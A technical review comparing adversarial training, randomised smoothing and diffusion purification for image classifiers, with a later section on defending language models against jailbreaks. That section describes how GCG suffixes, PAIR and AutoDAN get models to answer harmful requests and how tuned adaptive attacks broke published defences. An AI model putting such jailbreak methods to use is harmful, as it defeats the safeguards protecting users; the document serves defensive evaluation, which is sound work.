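On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, the best robust accuracy rose from 44.0% for Madry and colleagues' network to 65.9% in 2020, for a network with 91.1% clean accuracy. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* lists 71.1% for a network from 2023, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan quoted 73.7% as the leaderboard's best in 2024. Newer models may have exceeded that.

Much of the progress came from more data. In 2020, the same very large architecture reached 65.9% with extra training images and 57.1% without them. The total compute needed for training therefore depends on the size of the network and dataset as well as on the attack loop.

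The usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet is 4/255. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) lists three adversarially trained ResNet-50s, the best of which had 39.1% accuracy under PGD and 63.9% clean accuracy. These are older results for a fairly small network, so they probably understate what adversarial training can now achieve.

### Adversarial training against smoothing

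| | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | Whichever the training attack uses | ℓ2 |
| Proof | No | Yes |
| Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 91% (ℓ∞ model), 95% (ℓ2 model) | 75% with noise training, 88% with a diffusion denoiser, both at σ = 0.25 |
| Training cost per image | About 12 gradient calculations | One, for plain noise training |
| Prediction cost | One run of the network | 100 runs or more |

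The robustness of adversarial training and smoothing is most fairly compared at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, where both have strong results. The best adversarially trained network listed by Lee and Kim has 95.7% clean accuracy and 82.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. The best certified accuracy for smoothing at this radius, from Carlini and colleagues, is 65.5%. But 82.3% is an upper bound on the first classifier's true robustness and 65.5% is a lower bound on the second's, so these figures do not establish which is more robust. Adversarial training is clearly better on clean accuracy and compute per prediction, but only smoothing provides a guarantee.

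At ℓ∞ 8/255, the corresponding figures are 73.7% under attack and 24% certified. This gap also compares an upper bound on robust accuracy with a lower bound. Attacking both kinds of model gives better evidence. Nandy and colleagues say that smoothed classifiers do significantly worse under attack than adversarially trained ones.

Meymani and Razavi-Far compared adversarial training with smoothing on three image classifiers from the Kolmogorov–Arnold family, whose activation functions are learned. They trained one version of each classifier adversarially and another with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25, which predicted by a vote over 64 noisy copies of the input. Under PGD at 8/255, the adversarially trained versions kept 38% to 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the smoothed versions 11% to 35%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, adversarial training was more accurate for two of the three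 architectures and half a point behind on the third.

The attack favoured smoothing because it used the base classifier's gradients and did not account for the vote. A better attack on the vote would probably widen the gap. However, the smoothed models were trained only with plain noise, not with the stronger method of Salman and colleagues.

Two other findings in the same study need more caution. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, one smoothed architecture scored 72.6% accuracy on SVHN, but its undefended version scored 72.1%. PGD had reduced that undefended version to 25%. The Carlini–Wagner attack sets no fixed limit on the perturbation, so it should have defeated an undefended network almost every time. The study also reports a mean certified radius of 1.18 for one smoothed network. At σ = 0.25 and the usual failure probability, the certified radius can't exceed 1.09, even with a million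 noisy copies.

### Certifying an adversarially trained network

To combine adversarial training with smoothing's guarantee, Nandy and colleagues take an adversarially trained network, re-estimate its normalisation averages on noisy images, and use it as the base classifier for smoothing. At a fixed σ of 0.5, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks certified more images than a noise-trained one. On ImageNet, a network trained on ℓ2 attacks did so at radii above 1.5.

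They also propose choosing σ separately for each image, which raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 53.6% at radius 0.5 and 42.8% at radius 1.0. These figures are not valid certificates for a system that chooses σ this way, because it lacks the safeguard of Sun and colleagues' dual smoothing.

The claim that the system keeps the original clean accuracy has a similar gap. The system returns the original network's label but certifies only the smoothed network's label, so an attack could still change the returned label.

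### How diffusion purification works

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, the best-known purification defence. It puts a ready-made diffusion model in front of a ready-made classifier and needs no adversarial training. It has three steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the input by running part of the diffusion model's forward process.
2. Run the reverse process, which removes the noise in many small steps and adds a little fresh noise along the way.
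3. Classify the resulting image once.

The noise must be strong enough to mask the attacker's perturbation but weak enough to leave the object recognisable. According to *LightPure* (2024), 7.5% to 15% of the full forward process is enough, depending on the dataset. On a standard 1,000-step schedule, this means σ of about 0.13 to 0.26 for pixel values from 0 to 1, which is close to the lower noise levels used for smoothing. Lee and Kim found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose as the number of forward steps increased to 200 and then fell, while clean accuracy fell throughout.

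Diffusion denoised smoothing makes many noisy copies of an input, denoises each in a single step, and certifies the vote over their labels. DiffPure makes one noisy copy, denoises it over many steps, and returns one label without a certificate. It is therefore as vulnerable to repeated attempts as a defence that draws noise once per query.

Because DiffPure adds its noise first, the rest of the pipeline could serve as a base classifier for smoothing. A vote over enough runs would then have the usual certificate, but it would take a great deal of computation. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) points out that the computation per run grows in proportion to the number of denoising steps. Lee and Kim combined 40 runs at 200 forward steps, which raised clean accuracy by 8.2 points but left robust accuracy about the same.

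Taking fewer reverse steps saves time but reduces accuracy. In *ADBM* (2024), going from 100 steps to 10 lowered clean accuracy from 90.5% to 84.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 41.0%.

### How the claimed robustness fell

A proper attack on DiffPure has to calculate the gradient through every denoising step. Storing all the intermediate results can take more memory than a graphics card has. The DiffPure paper uses the adjoint method, which needs only constant memory because it recovers the intermediate states by solving a second equation. The resulting gradient is exact in theory, but in practice the numerical solver introduces errors that can send the attack in the wrong direction.

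Lee and Kim computed the gradient through a reverse process with fewer, larger steps. This gradient fits in memory, but it is exact only for a slightly different defence. Their PGD attack took 200 steps and averaged over 20 noise draws per step. *ADBM* avoided the approximation by recomputing intermediate results as needed. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
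|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | 81.5% |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack, adjoint gradients (original evaluation) | 70.6% |
| AutoAttack, shortened process | 63.6% |
| PGD with EOT, shortened process | 46.8% |
| PGD with EOT, full gradients | 45.8% |

The last two figures come from separate groups that calculated the gradient differently, so their agreement is reassuring. AutoAttack overestimated robustness by 17 points here.

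The same attack reduced the accuracy of GDMP, another diffusion defence, even more, from 75.6% to 24.1%. GDMP steers the reverse process towards the original input so that the purified image keeps its content, but that input also contains the attacker's perturbation. Without steering, accuracy under the new attack was 38.4%. A stronger form of steering reduced it to 6.9% while raising clean accuracy to 93.8%. The older BPDA attack did not reveal this difference, because all three versions had about 75% accuracy under it.

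Lee and Kim then designed a better purifier, which repeats the process eight times with increasing noise and combines ten such runs. With the larger of two classifiers, it reached 56.9% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 51.1% for DiffPure and 66.6% for the best adversarially trained network in their table. Purification does relatively better in ℓ2, where DiffPure reached 83.0% at a budget of 0.5, about the same as adversarial training's 82.3%.

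On ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255, DiffPure had 38.7% robust accuracy and 71.5% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 39.1% robust accuracy and 63.9% clean accuracy. DiffPure's higher clean accuracy is an advantage, but its robust accuracy is less certain than on CIFAR-10 because the ImageNet attack used only 20 steps.

Purification did not help networks that were already robust. One adversarially trained classifier's accuracy under PGD fell from 69.0% to 58.2% when Lee and Kim put a diffusion model in front of it, and to 53.0% when they doubled the number of forward steps. The purifier changes the image in ways the classifier was not trained on, which may reduce accuracy more than the noise improves it.

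DiffBreak, an attack introduced by Kassis and colleagues in 2025, makes smooth, low-frequency changes that a diffusion model tends to treat as part of the picture. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced the accuracy of one DiffPure variant and a one-step denoiser to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. This result can't be compared directly with those at 8/255 because DiffBreak limits how different the image looks rather than its distance in an ℓp norm. *TARO* also proposes a purifier and reports that it withstands the attack much better, but the direct attack covered only 64 images and was repeated three times.

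### How much of the rest comes from noise

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) gave the attacker the exact noise samples the defence would use, to separate the effects of randomness and denoising. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the purifier's accuracy was 71.9% under PGD with fresh noise, 59.3% with EOT, and 23.7% with known noise. On ImageNet at 4/255, it fell from 63.7% under BPDA to 29.5% with known noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) introduced the same kind of test and concluded that noise matters in both the forward and the reverse process. Yuezhang and Wei give that paper's CIFAR-10 result as 16.8%.

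By this measure, two thirds of the 71.9% came from randomness. But that starting figure came from a weak attack. If we start from Lee and Kim's 46.8% instead, about half of the remaining accuracy depends on the attacker not knowing the noise. (The comparison is approximate because the two studies' setups differ.)

Yuezhang and Wei describe the part that depends on randomness as gradient masking. They found that the perturbation from an EOT attack had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best one for a given set of noise samples. That explains why EOT falls short of the known-noise attack, but it does not show that a better attack could close the gap. A real attacker does not know the next noise sample, so they need a perturbation that works on most samples, and there may be no such perturbation within the budget.

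Certified smoothing would show a similar drop. An attacker who knows the noise in one copy can attack the base classifier at that point and may change its label, even when the majority vote provably stays the same. The 23.7% is therefore best read as a measure of the denoiser's contribution, not the accuracy of the defence in use. The fall from 71.9% to 46.8% probably reflects masking, since the stronger attack did not know the noise either. It is an open question how much of the other 23 points a better attack could remove.

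Yuezhang and Wei also explain that the denoiser helps by mapping similar inputs to nearly the same output when the noise is held fixed. A cloud of perturbed images with a radius of 1.00 shrank to 0.24, which leaves the attacker much less room to reach a decision boundary. With fresh noise for each image, the cloud grew to 3.28. Purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the originals, increasing the average ℓ2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64.

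Accuracy under known noise rose with stronger shrinkage, from 0.1% at 10 diffusion steps to 23.7% at 100 and 35.3% at 150. A version that ran only the reverse process reached 34.9% at 100 steps, so this part of the robustness does not require the noise that DiffPure adds at the start.

Plain noise of similar strength appears to provide less robustness than DiffPure. At 100 steps, DiffPure's initial noise is equivalent to σ of about 0.17. Stalder and colleagues' single-draw defence used σ of about 0.18 and kept 12.0% accuracy under attack at nearly the same budget. But its classifier was much weaker, with 68.5% clean accuracy compared with DiffPure's 90.1%, so the denoiser cannot account for all of the roughly 35-point difference in accuracy under attack. A fair comparison would train the same classifier with noise at σ = 0.17 and attack it using the same number of noise draws.

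### Combining noise with adversarial training

Adversarial training and smoothing act at different stages, so a defender can use both. *Smoothed Inference for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019) starts from an adversarially trained network with Gaussian noise in its weights, trains it further with noise in the input as well, and votes over several noisy copies. The vote is meant to raise accuracy under attack, not to provide a certificate. With ResNet-20, a very small network, the paper reports 60.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, 11.7 points above earlier work.

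That figure would have placed fourth on the late-2020 RobustBench list, behind three much larger networks. The ranking needs caution because those networks were tested with AutoAttack, and ordinary PGD is a weak test of a randomised vote. The paper develops an attack that averages over noisy copies, but presents it as useful mainly for adversarial training. All the base networks it describes were adversarially trained, so its results bear on what voting adds to such a network, not on whether the combination beats plain Gaussian smoothing.

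*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (Dhar, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents HyCAS, a defence that builds randomness into the network. HyCAS replaces each convolutional layer with three parallel branches that use random filters and random attention noise, and adds Gaussian noise to the input. The design limits how fast each layer's output can change with its input, and the paper derives a certificate from that limit. If no score can change by more than twice the distance the input moves, the gap between the top two scores shrinks by at most four times that distance, so the certified radius is a quarter of the gap.

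On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the paper reports 56.7% certified accuracy for HyCAS and 43.4% for plain smoothing. On ImageNet at the same radius, it reports 55.6% and 36.8%, but the smoothing results seem to be in the wrong columns. The table gives plain smoothing 45.9%, 36.8% and 28.7% at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for σ = 0.5. Cohen and colleagues reported almost exactly these values at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Their best result at radius 0.5 was 49%, which reduces HyCAS's lead from 19 points to about 7.

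Tuned smoothing does even better. Salman and colleagues reached 58% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 in 2019, and the diffusion version reached 71.1% on ImageNet, though with far larger models.

The HyCAS certificate also depends on a doubtful step. Dhar and colleagues show that each block at most doubles the distance between two inputs, and state that a network of stacked blocks has the same limit. In general it does not, because two blocks could multiply the distance by four and ten could multiply it by 1,024. Unless the blocks have another property that prevents this, the true certified radii could be much smaller than reported.

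HyCAS's claimed gain under attack is small, at most about 3.1 points, on a set of skin-lesion images. HyCAS draws new random filters and attention noise on every run, so an adaptive attack has to average over these as well as the Gaussian noise. An attack that averages over too few draws could account for the entire gain.

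## Smoothing as a baseline for language and vision-language models

Researchers have adapted smoothing to large language models, where the attacker usually wants a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. The defender can still perturb the input and take a vote over the outputs, but the noise can't be Gaussian, and the guarantee is much weaker.

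### Why Gaussian noise does not work on text

Shifting every pixel of an image by a small random amount produces another image, but text has no equivalent of a small shift. A computer stores the letter "a" as the number 97. No letter corresponds to 97.3, and 98 is "b", which is no closer to "a" in meaning than "q" is. Tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads, have the same problem.

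A language model turns each token into an embedding, a vector of real numbers to which noise can be added. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) perturbs these vectors instead of the characters and takes a majority vote. A Gaussian certificate for the embeddings would cover only changes within a small ℓ2 radius. It would not cover an attacker who adds words, because that changes the number of vectors.

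The perturbation budget also loses its purpose. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out that nobody inspects prompts by eye, so an attacker has no reason to keep the changes small. They instead limit the attacker's computation to 513,000 runs of the model.

Studies in this field report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets the model to answer. Most use two attacks, GCG and PAIR. GCG adds an optimised string of nonsense, called a suffix, to the end of the request. PAIR uses a second language model to write a readable prompt.

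### SmoothLLM step by step

The best-known text version of smoothing comes from Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*. It has five steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt, usually 20 or fewer.
2. Change q% of the characters in each copy at random.
3. Run the language model on every copy.
4. Use a judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases or another model, to decide whether each response is a jailbreak.
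5. If more than half of the responses are jailbreaks, return one of those at random. Otherwise, return one of the others.

Step 2 can swap scattered characters, replace a continuous run of them (a patch) or insert new ones. The method works because GCG suffixes are fragile. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of those to Llama 2, two openly available models. With swaps and more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%. With two copies and q = 10%, they fell to 13.9% and 3.1%. A tie counts as safe, so with two copies the attack has to succeed on both.

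A defender with a reliable judge could screen the model's ordinary response and skip the vote, so a fair test of SmoothLLM should compare it with that simpler defence. The judge can also distort the measured success rate. At q = 20%, the rate sometimes rose because the model replied that the prompt made no sense, and the judge counted that reply as a jailbreak because it contained no refusal phrase.

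Randomly changing characters in the prompt also makes the model less useful. With ten copies and q = 5%, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, which has two options per question, fell from 76.7% to 67.0% with patches and 62.1% with swaps. On OpenBookQA, which has four options, it fell from 33.8% to 26.8% with patches and 23.2% with swaps. Robey and colleagues describe the OpenBookQA scores as particularly close to the undefended ones, but guessing would score 25%, so the model lost most or all of its advantage over guessing.

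They also propose a variant that returns the response to the unchanged prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak, and report that it removes the drop in performance on an instruction-following test. Taken literally, this rule would return the harmful answer whenever the random changes defeated the attack. That contradicts the low attack success rates they report, so the published description probably omits a step.

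### A guarantee that depends on the attack

SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once k or more of the suffix's characters have changed. Let α be the probability that one random copy changes at least that many. The defence then succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N,

which is the chance that at least half of the copies defeat the attack.

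Take a prompt of 168 characters with a 96-character suffix, close to the averages in the Llama 2 experiments, and suppose that k = 5. At q = 5%, each copy changes eight characters, and α is about 51%. A vote over ten copies then succeeds about 66% of the time. At q = 10%, α is about 99% and the vote almost never fails. (These figures use the standard count of ways to choose characters from the suffix. The formula printed in *SmoothLLM* gets this count wrong.)

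SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that the attack is fragile, which the defender needs to establish. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who finds a more robust suffix or writes a readable prompt. The Gaussian certificate needs no such assumption, because it covers every perturbation within its radius.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested the assumption that an attack always fails once enough of its characters change, using two seven-billion-parameter models. The attack success rate fell as more characters changed, but it did not reach zero. For GCG with swaps on Llama 2, the fitted curve gives a success rate of 5.8% after five changes and 2.0% after ten, and never drops below 1.3%. The paper calls the assumption overly conservative, but its data show that the assumption is too optimistic, because some attacks still succeed.

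Their replacement allows a changed suffix to succeed with probability up to ε, which lowers the guaranteed α by a factor of 1 − ε. This is more realistic, but they estimate ε by averaging over many suffixes, while the voting formula requires a value for each one. If the average is 5% because one suffix in twenty survives the changes every time, extra copies will never stop that suffix. The estimate also comes from existing attacks that do not adapt to the defence.

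### Filtering, paraphrasing and retokenising

Jain and colleagues tested simpler defences that need no vote. A perplexity filter measures how surprising a language model finds the prompt. It calculates

−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

the average surprise per token over n tokens, and rejects the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value among a collection of plain harmful requests. Paraphrasing asks another model to reword the prompt. Retokenisation leaves the text alone but randomly splits some tokens into smaller pieces, so "studying" might become "study" and "ing".

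The table gives the success rate of GCG in per cent on two small models, with the cost to ordinary use.

| Defence | Vicuna | Guanaco | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 96 | – |
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 0 | Rejects 11% (Vicuna) and 6% (Guanaco) of ordinary prompts |
| Paraphrasing | 5 | 33 | Response quality falls by roughly 10–15% |
| Retokenisation | 52 | 52 | Win rate against a reference model falls by 7 and 4 points |

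Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's effect on Guanaco, since the model answered 31% of the harmful requests even without an attack. It could not help Alpaca, a third model, which answered 95% of them without an attack. Retokenisation raised the share of plain harmful requests that Vicuna answered from 6% to 11%, so disturbing the input can weaken a model's refusals as well as weakening an attack.

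The filter also did fairly well against attackers who knew about it. When they optimised for fluent text as well as for success, their attacks usually became much less effective. The best variant succeeded 52% of the time before filtering, and about a third of its prompts passed a stricter filter that checks ten tokens at a time. Paraphrasing was less secure, because an existing optimiser with full access to the paraphrasing model could defeat it in the example tested.

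Robey and colleagues later compared the filter with SmoothLLM, using ten copies and q = 5%. These are average attack success rates over four models, in per cent:

| Defence | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 53.0 |
| Removing words not in a dictionary | 3.8 | 53.0 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.5 | 35.8 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.8 | 21.3 |

A filter that needs one pass over the prompt does as well against GCG as SmoothLLM, which runs the model ten times. Testing a new defence only on nonsense suffixes like GCG's therefore does not show that it beats the filter. SmoothLLM does better than the filter on PAIR's prompts, which are readable and give the filter little to detect.

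### Rewording copies and erasing tokens

Semantic smoothing keeps the vote but replaces typing errors with changes that preserve the meaning. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) have the model itself transform each copy of the prompt by correcting the spelling, changing the tense, substituting synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing or reformatting. A small trained network chooses the transformation, and usually picks summaries for suspicious prompts and light edits, such as spelling corrections, for ordinary ones. The method has no certificate.

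Erase-and-check has one, and it does not require the attack to be fragile. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, use a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. To defend against added suffixes, the procedure has three steps:

1. Check the whole prompt with the filter.
2. Delete the last token and check again, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens.
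3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any version.

If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so a filter that flags the original also flags the attacked prompt. With Llama 2 as the filter, this certified 92% of harmful prompts. A small classifier trained for the task certified all 120 test prompts. With up to 20 tokens erased, Llama 2 correctly passed 97% of safe prompts and the classifier passed 98%.

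The certified figure is the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests. A filter that flagged everything would score 100%, so the figure means little without the result on safe prompts. The certificate also covers only added tokens, not rewording. If the attacker can insert a block anywhere, the filter has many more shortened versions to check, such as 810 for a 50-token prompt with d = 20. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the versions in the suffix case, which detected over 90% of GCG attacks on the filter but gave no guarantee.

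### What adaptive evaluation found

Ji and colleagues tested these defences in two ways. In the transfer test, they computed attacks on the undefended model and applied them to the defended one. In the direct test, they ran the attack against the defended model. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna in per cent, and the share of instructions the model followed correctly on ordinary prompts. The AutoDAN attack automatically refines handwritten jailbreaks.

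| Defence | PAIR, transfer | PAIR, direct | AutoDAN, direct | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 76 | 90 | 46.8 |
| Model screens its own response | 30 | 44 | 70 | 28.7 |
| Paraphrasing | 36 | 70 | 60 | 29.8 |
| SmoothLLM (swaps) | 46 | 48 | 56 | 18.7 |
| Erase-and-check | 10 | 28 | 60 | 22.9 |
| Semantic smoothing | 20 | 34 | 42 | 44.2 |

Every defence looked better in the transfer test than in the direct test. Paraphrasing appeared to stop 64% of PAIR attacks in the transfer test, but it reduced their success only from 76% to 70% in the direct test. Screening the model's own response worked slightly better than SmoothLLM against PAIR and left the model more useful, though SmoothLLM worked better against AutoDAN. Each rate comes from only 50 requests, so differences of a few points are not strong evidence that one defence is better.

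Semantic smoothing has the best balance in the table, but it has an advantage in some columns because Ji and colleagues trained its selection network on other prompts from GCG, PAIR and the same instruction test. AutoDAN, which was not part of that training, still succeeded against it 42% of the time.

Even the direct test is fairly weak, because it runs existing attacks without redesigning them for each defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) criticise this practice in *The Attacker Moves Second*, where they tuned several kinds of attack to 12 recent defences and gave the attacker a large computing budget. Most of the defences had reported attack success near zero, but the tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Human attackers in a competition with over 500 participants also broke every defence they faced. These rates are not estimates for SmoothLLM,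 because the 12 include defences that work quite differently from smoothing, such as adding instructions to the prompt or training the model on known attacks.

Nasr and colleagues' study weakens the evidence from SmoothLLM's own adaptive test. Robey and colleagues could not run GCG directly on SmoothLLM because its random changes and vote block the gradient. They instead attacked a differentiable substitute and transferred the resulting prompts to SmoothLLM, where they were no stronger than ordinary GCG prompts. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and recommend methods that search over the text itself. The attack may therefore have failed because its optimiser was poor, as often happened with image defences that masked gradients.

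### Gaussian noise in vision-language models

Gaussian noise can be added directly to the image input of a vision-language model. However, Wang and Zuo (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, found that Gaussian noise alone weakened the safeguards of many models, which they attribute to safety training without noisy images. Fine-tuning on noisy images made attacks succeed less often while preserving the models' ordinary abilities. Adding noise to the input of a model not trained on noisy images is therefore a poor baseline, as it was for image classifiers.

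The defence against stronger, optimised perturbations puts a diffusion model in front of the fine-tuned model. The diffusion model turns the attacker's perturbation into something close to Gaussian noise, which the fine-tuned model can handle. In the reported tests, this greatly reduced the effect of attacks at several strengths. Other diffusion defences lost much of their reported accuracy when attacked with better gradients, so this one needs to be tested the same way.

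In principle, the Gaussian certificate also applies to the image input of a vision-language model. If the text stays fixed, the model and a judge that labels its responses "refuses" or "complies" together form a base classifier with two classes. A majority vote over noisy copies of the image would then have a certified radius, but each prompt would require a hundred or more runs of a large model, and the certificate would not cover changes to the text.

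### Which methods serve as baselines now

Perplexity filtering, paraphrasing and SmoothLLM are the usual simple baselines. Ji and colleagues compared semantic smoothing with paraphrasing, SmoothLLM and erase-and-check when they introduced it. Recent attack papers also test against these baselines. *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) tests its attack against perplexity filtering and a version of SmoothLLM with six copies and 10% of characters changed. *MemPoison* (2026), which studies attacks on the stored memory of AI agents, calls perplexity filtering a common defence and also tests paraphrasing. It found that strict filtering suppressed some older attacks but could not stop its own attack without a noticeable loss of usefulness.

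These papers show that the simple defences are still used, but not what share of new work includes them. Gaussian noise applies naturally only to models that accept images or to tests that perturb embeddings. For text, a perplexity filter is the baseline against nonsense suffixes that needs the least compute, and SmoothLLM is the closest counterpart to randomised smoothing.

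## How to test a new defence against the Gaussian baseline

Comparing a new defence with plain Gaussian noise is an easy way to check how much of the defence's gain comes from its own mechanism. But the comparison means little if the tester picks an arbitrary noise level, gives one defence more computation, or attacks one less thoroughly.

### Setting up a fair comparison

A full comparison has six steps:

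1. Use the dataset, norm and perturbation budget that the new defence claims, and give the baseline the same network, training images and pre-training.
2. Train the baseline at several noise levels and choose the one whose clean accuracy matches the new defence's.
3. Allow both sides the same computation per prediction.
4. Attack both adaptively, and strengthen each attack until accuracy stops falling.
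5. Replace the new mechanism with plain noise, leave everything else in place, and attack again.
6. Certify the baseline on the same test images.

The second step matters because more noise usually increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. Suppose a new defence has 80% clean accuracy, and noise-trained versions of the same network have 88%, 84%, 81% and 76% at σ = 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. The new defence should be compared with the version at σ = 0.15, which is closest in clean accuracy. The version at σ = 0.05 would do better on clean images but look fragile under attack.

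Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a rule of this kind in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. For each simple defence, they try a grid of settings and take the one that loses the most clean accuracy without losing more than the new defence does. They tested diffusion purifiers in front of an AI agent that looks at a web page and picks one of five products. One purifier, DC-4, lost 3.0 points of clean accuracy and kept 85.0% accuracy under attack. Under the matching rule, the best of JPEG compression, colour rounding and Gaussian noise kept 40.0%. Without the rule, the most robust JPEG setting kept 68.3% but lost 7.5 points of clean accuracy. The purifier's lead is therefore 45 points or 17, depending on how much clean accuracy the user will give up. A plot of robust accuracy against clean accuracy would show both leads.

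This test was easy for the purifier in one respect, because the matched Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of only 8/255, while the attacker could change each colour value by up to 64/255. The noise was added to the input of an off-the-shelf model, and a model trained on noise could have tolerated more of it. The attacker also did not know about any of the defences.

Matching computation is simplest when the new defence runs the network once, because it can then be compared with noise training and single-draw noise, which also need one run. If the new defence takes as much computation as 50 runs, the baseline should vote over about 50 noisy copies. Voting alone can change the results substantially. On questions about text in photographs, Lin, Guo and colleagues found that DC-4 lost 10.8 points of clean accuracy with single draws but only 4.0 with a vote over 20 draws. A tester who gave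 the purifier 20 draws and the noise baseline one would credit the purifier with a gain that came from the vote.

The tester should run both defences on the same images and compare the results image by image. Suppose the 30% robust accuracy of the elaborate defence in the earlier example, and the 28% of the noise baseline, each come from 1,000 images. If each defence were tested on different images, the margin of error on the difference would be about four points, so the two-point lead could easily be luck. The margin shrinks to about 1.5 points if the images are the same and the defences disagree on only 60 of them, with the new defence correct on 40 of those and the baseline on 20.

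### Replacing the new mechanism with noise

Many defences combine a new idea with noise, extra data or adversarial training, and the fifth step separates their effects. For example, Stalder and colleagues tested noise alone on CIFAR-10 as well as noise combined with a bilateral filter. Under EOT, noise alone gained 11.8 points and the filter added 6.9, for a total of 18.7.

The filter alone gained only one point, but combining it with noise works better than noise alone. A tester who compared only the filter alone with noise alone would have rejected it. Four versions are therefore worth testing: the undefended network, noise alone, the new mechanism alone, and both together.

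When a defence includes Gaussian blur, the blur can account for all of the improvement. *Dithering Defense* (2026) rounds each colour to one of K levels, spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels, and then applies a Gaussian blur. With eight levels and no blur, accuracy under the SIA attack was 6.42%. Adding blur at these higher settings raised accuracy only to the level of blur alone, so dithering contributed nothing measurable. With two levels, dithering did help, giving 27.79% accuracy by itself and 80.21% with blur, the best result among all the methods compared.

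Those attacks ignored the defence. When the attack took it into account, accuracy with blur alone fell by only 2.4 points. An attacker can calculate the gradient of blur exactly, so such a small drop is reason to suspect the attack was weak.

A similar replacement can test parts of a complicated defence. DC-4 comes from a method that adds more noise to the parts of an image the model attends to and less elsewhere, and another purifier in the same study estimates a separate noise level for each image. On the shopping pages, Lin, Guo and colleagues found that the diffusion model was useful, but neither refinement added robustness over one fixed noise level for the whole image at matched clean accuracy.

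The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues also recommend checking the attack by running it on the network with the defensive parts removed. Defences often include other changes that have nothing to do with security, such as an extra layer that restores lost clean accuracy, and the tester keeps these in place. If the network still seems robust, these changes are probably interfering with the attack.

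### Testing the attack first

All these comparisons depend on attacks that work. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a way to find out, modelled on the unit tests that programmers use to check small pieces of code. They alter the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then see whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the test has four steps:

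1. Sample some points near the image, well inside the perturbation budget, and at least one point at the edge of the budget.
2. Keep every layer of the network except the last. Train a new last layer that gives one label to the image and the nearby points, and another label to the edge points. Skip the image if the layer cannot separate them perfectly.
3. Run the original attack on the altered network, starting from the clean image. Each edge point is a valid adversarial example, so a good attack should succeed.
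4. Try about as many random points as the attack had steps. If random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test was too easy to mean much.

An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences that all turned out to be much weaker than claimed, and 11 of the evaluations failed.

Nobody had previously broken two of the defences that failed. In the evaluation of the first, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because a mistake in the code let the batch normalisation averages change during the attack. With that fixed and 75 attack steps instead of 20, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The second defence tried to detect adversarial examples, but its evaluation had attacked only the classifier. Attacking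 the detector as well cut the defence's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One misused a sound attack by pushing images away from the label the network had predicted instead of the correct label, so the attack could correct a mistake the network had already made. The test could not reveal this error because the altered network labels every starting image correctly. In the other evaluation, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

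Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient. A failed test is a reason to distrust a claim of high robustness, but an attack that fails the test can still show that a defence is weak. In four cases, the improved attack still scored below 95% on the test but greatly reduced the defence's accuracy.

Noise makes the test harder to set up. At σ = 0.25, noisy copies of two images that are 0.5 apart overlap so much that no classifier can tell them apart more than 84% of the time. The last layer therefore can't be right on every noisy copy, so the planted label has to win the majority vote instead. Zimmermann and colleagues designed their version of the test for networks with an ordinary last layer and expect researchers to adapt it to other designs.

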